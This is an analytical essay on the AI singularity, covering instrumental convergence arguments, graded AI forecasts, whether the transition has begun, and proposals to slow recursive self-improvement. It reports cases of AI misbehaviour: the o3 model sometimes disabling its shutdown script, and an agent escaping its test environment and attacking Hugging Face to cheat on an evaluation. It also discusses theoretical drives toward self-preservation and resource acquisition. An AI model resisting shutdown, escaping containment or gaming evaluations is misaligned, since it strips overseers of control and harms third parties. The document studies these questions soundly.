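In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play good chess. He argued that if it were capable enough, it would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to get more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goals. It would do all this even if nobody had designed it to fear death or love power.

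Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means is called instrumental convergence. Money, for example, is useful both to somebody who wants to cure malaria and to somebody who wants to own a yacht. But a monk who has taken a vow of poverty will turn it down, so the prediction is about most people, not all.

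"Most" is harder to define for possible superintelligences. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow approached the problem by considering an agent whose desires are picked at random. He found that such an agent would tend to make choices that left less to chance, kept its desires the same and gave it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports the idea that superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe.

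A simple example shows why an AI might tend to keep more choices open. Suppose the world can end up in one of four states, and an AI is equally likely to prefer any of them. One button leads only to state A. Another lets the AI choose later between B, C and D. The AI has a 75% chance of pressing the second button. Since switching an AI off usually leaves it with no further choices, and money usually gives it more, this offers some support for Omohundro and Bostrom after all. But the figure depends on how we divide up the states. If B, C and D differ only in the colour of the curtains, we might count them as one state, and the chance falls to 50%.

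In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that this idea always helps us predict what an agent will do. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease may gain more from controlling a laboratory than from controlling a bank. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

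In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question even the tendency to keep the same goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If you stop wanting to run a marathon, it isn't irrational to stop training. This seems right about people, who often change their minds without choosing to. It is less convincing for a machine like Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, which would judge any change of goal by the goal it still had.

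Some evidence comes from real systems, though they are far from superintelligent. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then found that the behaviour disappeared in the models they tested when the instructions said clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This looks more like confusion about the task than a determination to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot has no separate wish to survive either, and resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish.

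In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, Vinge raised a different difficulty, though he did not mention these predictions. He imagined a worldwide network of minds that constantly joined together and split apart, much as bacteria exchange genes. The losers of a competition would not die, because the winners would absorb the losers' knowledge. It is not obvious what self-preservation would mean for such a mind, or which of its goals it would try to keep.

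But the prediction about resources could still come true if most AI systems don't try to gain them. Suppose only one in ten does, and those systems increase their holdings by 10% a year while the others' holdings stay the same. If all of them start with the same amount and nobody interferes, that tenth will own about 93% of the total after 50 years. Bostrom's prediction about space would require only one superintelligence that wanted to expand. It could begin to colonise the galaxy even if none of the others did, unless they stopped it.

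## How good have forecasts of the transition been?

People have been predicting when superhuman machines would arrive for about sixty years, so we can now check some of their forecasts. We should judge predictions of what will be built separately from predictions of when, because a forecaster may get only one right. Good correctly expected vast neural circuits. But in a passage that Vinge quoted in 1993, he also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

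Vinge's dates for the singularity could still prove right, but he may have been wrong about how it would come about. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI, yet the systems people argue about in 2026 are AI.

### The dates

Vinge first said that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, which meant by 2023. But the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

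Vinge based these dates on computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. Vinge also said that if his forecast failed, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Instead, computing power kept growing.

Kurzweil's best-known dates come from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. The merger would depend on connecting brains to computers, so the first date could be right even if the second is badly wrong.

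Three forecasters are a small sample. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Someone who predicts AI "in twenty years" every year gives a different arrival date each time, so at most one of those predictions can be right.

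*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People often cite the finding as proof that expertise is worthless here.

People who publish predictions are also not typical of their field. In a survey from the early 1970s, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Later surveys may have put the date too late. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys since 1972 that asked when AI would reach roughly human level. Every combined forecast gave a date after 2030, and from 2016 onwards most shifted later, to between 2040 and 2070. Experts were therefore becoming more cautious as the methods behind today's AI were taking off.

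In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), none chose the next ten years, a period that has just ended, while 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25, and 25% chose never.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
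|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2001 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People merge with computers around 2045 | Open |
| AI society fellows, 2016 | No superintelligence within ten years | Right, unless it has already arrived |

### Vinge's warning signs

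In a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) warned against forecasts like these. He advised his audience not to trust a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, but to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. His own four scenarios were a collapse of computing, a levelling-off, the singularity, and a world in which computers enforce the law everywhere. He had already named several symptoms of the singularity, and three of them are worth checking now.

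**Lasting unemployment.** In 1993 Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to a small elite.

This has not happened so far, though there are hints of it among the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026), so AI can't be the whole explanation there.

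The fact that the forecast unemployment hasn't happened is only weak evidence against a singularity. If firms take years to reorganise around AI, very capable machines could exist well before many people lose their jobs.

**Radical ideas that soon become commonplace.** Vinge thought ideas would spread faster and faster, and that the singularity would become a commonplace idea. The second prediction has come true, since company heads now discuss the singularity on podcasts, but it took 33 years. This is the least useful of the signs because Vinge gave no way to measure it, and the internet would have made ideas spread faster even without progress in AI.

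Vinge's best forecast was about **software that people grow instead of specifying**. In 1998 he wrote that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or biological terms. In 2012, within that period, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to change its methods. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the network's creators, later said that language systems worked better when they started with no linguistic knowledge. The finished system had plenty, but "it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune, 2026).

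Vinge even expected people to trust trained systems with their lives, as they had trusted dogs. Passengers in self-driving cars now do so. But this sign is evidence only against Murphy's Counterpoint, the future in which large software projects keep collapsing. It doesn't help distinguish a runaway from decades of fast, steady progress, because both would use trained systems.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

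Most older predictions were about a distant event that forecasters rarely defined the same way. Since 2025, people have made many forecasts with exact questions and near deadlines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own.

Todd found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated its progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests treating their prediction of six months as six to 18 months.

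| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
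| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

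Forecasters were wrong by several months about revenue and the length of software tasks, which were already following measured trends. The median researcher was wrong by about 28 years about when an AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems, which no AI had done before. Todd also missed it, giving it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that needed a new insight.

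Forecasters will not necessarily keep being too cautious. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. If progress had fallen back to its earlier pace, the same forecasters might have looked too bold, and Todd might have concluded that in his article.

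A different choice of forecasts gives a much less flattering picture of the optimists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows twelve of the loudest public predictions. By August five had come due and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

- Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
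- Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

These results are more consistent with Todd's than they appear. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd's correction allows for a delay of that length. Hinton's miss is different because he predicted what would happen to a profession, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

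### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. It described AI progress month by month up to a takeoff in 2027, in which AI first automates coding and then becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

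Some forecasts erred in the opposite direction from Todd's and overestimated progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. However, they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

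The scenario's results have since improved. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the actual pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. It is odd for forecasters to assess their own work, but they have published the individual predictions and outcomes for anyone to check. The scenario has been closer to events than most of the cautious forecasts, though many readers dismissed it as science fiction.

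Its authors' expectations have been much less steady. One milestone they follow is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that it had moved to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027. A shift of about two years in eight months suggests that at least one of these estimates was misjudged.

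The three authors also disagree with one another, although they share a model and most of their evidence:

| August 2026 forecast for the automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They interpreted METR's study of Anthropic as showing that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI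 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

They deserve credit for announcing the surprise so quickly and naming the forecast it contradicted. But the new date depends heavily on METR's estimate, which includes a guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused, so the date could move back again.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several people who build AI say that the singularity has arrived or nearly arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" in May 2026, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up". In July Altman said we were in the singularity, and Musk agreed. On 22 November Musk went further, writing that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mark (2026) records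 in *Elon Musk*.

Two weeks later, Altman contradicted his July claim. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a podcast in which he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Musk used the word loosely too. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) passes on a report that on the same day he also greeted the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. Safer cars don't show that machines have surpassed human intelligence or begun to improve themselves.

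Much of the July excitement came from a security failure in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, blamed incompetent security. An escape is a poor test of whether a singularity has arrived, because a fairly simple program can escape when security is weak and an obedient superintelligence might never try to.

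Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* proposes asking whether AI is reaching or surpassing human abilities and whether a self-reinforcing cycle has begun. These questions match two of the three meanings that Bostrom distinguished in 1998, superintelligence and very fast progress. The third meaning, unpredictability, needs a separate test.

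A superintelligence would have to beat the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that would be a start, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and making a Nobel-quality discovery. They meant the list as a test of human-level AI, and Marcus puts the singularity a step beyond that. AI already has a strong case for superintelligence in mathematics, where it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. But AI companies still need people for the most important parts of training a model. A superintelligence should be good at those parts, so Musk's "unequivocal" is wrong.

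The second test concerns the cycle in which AI improves itself. In July 2026, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* denied that AI could make itself smarter. AI still can't do this alone, but it now helps people improve AI. In Live Science's article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that feeling we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are, because an exponential curve looks flat behind you and steep ahead from every point on it. He concludes that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight.

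Seth is right about exponential curves, but on a hyperbolic curve each doubling takes less time than the last, and people can measure this as it happens. A convincing case for hyperbolic growth would need several such doublings in a row, with little growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. The speed-up at Anthropic is at most the first step in such a series.

Forecasting contests can test whether the transition is unpredictable. If the world had passed Vinge's prediction horizon, well-informed forecasts would be no better than uninformed guesses, but they have been better. Todd found two mistakes in his method, corrected them by the end of 2025, and forecast more accurately afterwards. The AI Futures Project's surprise in November is some evidence of unpredictability, but anyone who makes dozens of forecasts should expect a few events they gave a 4% chance. Many such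 surprises, across many forecasters, would be much better evidence for a singularity than a post by Musk.

### From the near side to the far side

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two are useful. Where a measured trend exists, good forecasters have recently been off by months, and they can learn from each result in time to improve their next forecast.

Even so, forecasts of AI's abilities are a surprisingly poor guide to its consequences. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. They were right about this despite being badly wrong about what the machines would be able to do. If they had seen the 2026 test scores in advance, many would probably have made less accurate economic forecasts.

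Forecasts about life after a transition have the further problem that none can be checked yet, so forecasters can't learn from past mistakes and nobody can tell which of them are good at it. The transition would also be the first event of its kind, and forecasters were wrong by decades about another first, an AI solving a famous mathematical problem. Current tests can't measure abilities that far beyond today's, because a system that scores 94% on FrontierMath can gain only six more points, however much better it becomes. A trend can also hold for years and then break, as the one in the 1960 doomsday formula for population did.

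Altman can try OpenAI's models before the public can, yet he said on a podcast that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He would not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people keep control of it. Both follow from the same events in 2025 and 2026, so even predicting those years perfectly would not show which ending is more likely.

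## Can such a transition be steered or slowed?

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom pointed out that trying to make a singularity go well makes sense only if people can predict something about the world after it. People choose between actions by comparing what they expect each one to lead to. If nobody can anticipate how today's actions will affect the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one action to another, for example to train an AI carefully rather than carelessly.

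Bostrom's dilemma is easier to resolve by giving up the belief that the transition's results are completely unpredictable than by giving up on steering it. People can sometimes predict a smarter agent's results without predicting its moves, and steering requires even less foresight. A driver who fastens a seat belt doesn't know whether they will crash, only that the belt improves their odds if they do. Even someone who keeps the belief could reasonably try to delay the transition if they think life is going fairly well now.

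Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not prevent the singularity but could still influence it, because "we are the initiators" and have the freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where something small sets off even the largest slide, and warned that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". In 1998 he wrote that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

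According to the avalanche remark, small acts can have enormous effects, but people may not know which acts are good. Both claims are plausible, and the second makes the first much less encouraging.

### How early accidents become permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how positive feedback can make small events decisive. This is called path dependence because the result depends on the order of events.

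Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buys their favourite unless the other technology is 20 customers ahead. The advantages of joining the larger group, such as cheaper parts and more repair shops, then outweigh their preference, and from then on everyone buys the leader. On average this happens after 400 customers.

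At the start, technologies A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. If someone gives A away to five extra people on the first day, its chance rises to 62.5%. Giving B away to five people after A has won changes nothing. Once A is 1,000 customers ahead, someone would have to give B to nearly a thousand people to reopen the contest. If having more customers brought no advantage, each technology would end up with about half the market and the five gifts would hardly matter.

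Arthur thought American nuclear power had followed this pattern. The navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines in the 1950s. The experience engineers gained with them helped the same design dominate power stations, although many experts thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better if they had been developed as much. Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubted that markets often stay stuck with a much worse product, because somebody can make money by helping people switch. They may well be right about ordinary products, but their argument assumes that people remain free to switch.

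Advanced AI might remove that freedom. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions, and possibly trillions, of years. The institution could store its goals digitally in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point in the text, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a million. The institution could also compare its AI systems with stored earlier versions and replace any that had drifted.

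Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will bring it about. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which it might have if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. But if lock-in is feasible, decisions made around the time of the transition could matter for far longer than political decisions usually do.

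### Knowing which way to push

In Arthur's model, an extra early customer for technology A always makes A more likely to win, but doesn't make it the better technology. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate reason to think that an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman gives the example of a bandit who destroys a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC but spares a pregnant woman out of pity. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and almost anything people do may affect who is born centuries later.

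Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many cases where an act has unpredictable long-term effects are less troubling than they look. Helping someone across the road delays traffic slightly, which might change who is conceived that night. But helping is no more likely than walking past to lead to the birth of a future tyrant, so you can ignore these effects and help. The choice is harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, slowing down the most careful AI company might give it time to find a dangerous flaw, or it might let a careless rival take the lead.

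Suppose someone can say only that the chance of a slowdown being for the best is between 30% and 70%. A small bonus, such as lower electricity bills, wouldn't decide the matter, because the uncertainty is much larger than the bonus. This differs from the toss of a fair coin, where the two options are exactly equal and any small bonus would decide between them.

A common reply is that people who don't know which way to go should keep their options open. Suppose an irreversible step is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so taking it now is worth 0 on average. If waiting loses 10 but lets people learn which it is, they can take the step only when it is good, and waiting is worth 40 on average. If they learn nothing by waiting, they lose 10. In this example, waiting is better than acting now if the chance of learning the answer is above 20%.

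Waiting can do real harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay also has unknown long-run effects, so keeping options open does not fully avoid Greaves's problem. The argument for keeping them open is most persuasive for outcomes that nobody could undo, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because no later discovery would help the people who had made the mistake.

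### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Another response to not knowing what is good is to let something more intelligent work it out. Yudkowsky recommended this in the 1998 exchange, when he was a teenager. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better at discovering the ultimate good, more likely to act on it and better equipped to bring it about. He also argued that if they exterminated people, they would have compelling reasons. He thought it a "hideously bad idea" to program an AI with arbitrary goals, even for safety. He admitted that if morality was not a matter of truth, he could be "suicidally wrong".

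In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later essay about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument behind this confidence:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Since philosophers have failed to find it, people should build a superintelligence to find it for them.

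The argument leaves out the possibility that things matter to people even though no logic compels every mind to care about them. In that case, a superintelligence could fully understand what people mean by "right" and still do something else. Yudkowsky realised he had assumed, without stating it, that whatever could compel any mind to act must be what people call right. He also regretted excusing his vague reasoning as a hurried best guess.

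Yudkowsky's views changed in stages. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treated benevolence as something engineers had to design. He wanted an AI that would do the friendly thing even if its programmers had defined friendliness wrongly, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. But he still saw this work as a precaution, because he was not sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips.

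According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the decisive change in his thinking came while he was writing a science fiction story. The plot needed a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. Nothing about such a process makes that range a good one. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, leaving behind things like computers with no programs to run.

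In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue that designers should aim for reliable motives rather than predictable results. They point out that nobody could tell from inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection could show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. They also expect good motives to last, just as a machine built to make paperclips would refuse to change its goal.

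Fixing an AI's values too early is dangerous. An AI that had kept the values of 1800 might now be trying to restore slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might instead do what people would ask for if they knew more and thought faster. The idea is attractive, but nobody knows how to specify it, and people who knew more might still disagree with each other.

Yudkowsky's later position is much more convincing than his earlier one, since people can be both brilliant and cruel. But inspecting an AI's goals has turned out to be much harder than hoped. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's aim into its code, whereas today's AI systems acquire their aims in training, so nobody can simply look them up.

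### A century in ten years

Even if AI systems had good goals, people would still have many decisions to make. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They imagine everything since 1925 happening in ten years. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to think and negotiate at their usual speed.

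MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many problems to arrive close together, including new weapons, attempts to seize power, disputes over resources in space, and the question of whether digital minds have rights. People could leave some of these to superintelligent advisers, but others may be settled before such advisers exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start working on those now.

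Early agreements can also be easier to reach, because nobody knows yet who will lose from them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, before either knew which of them would land people on the Moon first, and both gave up the right to claim it as territory.

### Putting a brake on the loop

If the danger comes from positive feedback, one remedy is to add negative feedback on purpose. In the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, "pacing" means intentionally slowing the development of AI's abilities, and the biggest question is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI.

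In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the strictest proposal, its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Its many signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods.

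Company leaders have proposed limiting the speed of AI development instead of banning it. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AI models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

In September Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, as he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the whole internet.

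He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were so weak that studying them to prevent later dangers seemed like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn an enormous amount from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can check compliance.

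In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

A simple calculation suggests how much a wait would help. It uses the loop with r at 2, in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. It assumes that improvements arrive steadily and that each can help with research only after the wait, while older versions keep working.

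| Wait | First ten doublings take | Next ten take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 5 weeks |
| 14 days | 3.5 years | 3 months |
| 90 days | 4.5 years | 8 months |

The 90-day wait delays the first thousandfold improvement by about 15 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and the 14-day wait delays it by about three months. Any fixed wait also rules out a blow-up, because the speed of research then depends on slightly older models, which can't be infinitely good. But progress still accelerates. Even with the 90-day wait, the second thousandfold improvement takes less than a sixth as long as the first.

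To stop the acceleration, restraints on AI have to tighten as it improves, just as Benford's resistive term has to grow faster than the growth it opposes. A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could work this way. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt "common limits" on how capable their models may become, and would cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. The limits would not expire on a fixed date, so if safety research stalled, companies would have to keep their models within the current limit.

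Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the company trains it for particular tasks. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more useful for AI research.

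Sanders reports that in December Altman called for governments to cap AI's intelligence relative to human intelligence, so that people could still follow what was happening and "make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and said this conclusion was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

Altman's proposal aims to prevent unpredictability, which Vinge thought was inherent in the transition. The proposal would be hard to turn into law because no single scale compares AI with people, who are still better at some things and worse at others.

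Altman did not want the limit to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer route, but he was sure of little more than that it might give people more options. He feared that it would create "a rather sinister elite" of enhanced individuals. If only some people get smarter, loosening the limit as they improve could leave everyone else behind.

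### What people have agreed so far

Existing agreements are voluntary and mostly concern inspection. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the government's new name for AI in general. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

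Anthropic has done more on its own. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work there, and Parekh reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also published measurements of how much of its AI research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
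| Safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies have agreed, voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluators | In place at Anthropic, proposed as law |
| Hotline with China for AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to set it up |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 days proposed as law |
| Common limits on capability | Proposed, with some data shared |
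| Limit on AI's intelligence relative to people | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed in a public statement |

So far, the only limits on speed in the table are ones that one company set for itself and could drop. Legislation may follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, endorses two California bills introduced on 7 December, AB 1 and SB 27, but thinks both still need work.

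### Can competitors hold back?

Vinge thought competition would defeat any restraint. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He had the same objection to building strict rules into an AI, since rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a rival without them.

Arms treaties have a mixed record of restraining competitors. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme. But the superpowers largely kept the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because fallout would have revealed a violation. Competitors can hold back if they can check on each other and think that racing would be worse.

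A country's view of the risk can change whether racing is in its interest. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100 and a shared slowdown at 60, and would be sure to win if it raced while its rival slowed down. If racing is safe, it will race. If racing could cause a catastrophe, which the country values at −500, it will prefer the slowdown once the chance of catastrophe is above about 7%. This gives researchers some influence over the race. Good evidence of danger can make restraint attractive even to a selfish government, though the government must still believe that its rival is slowing down too.

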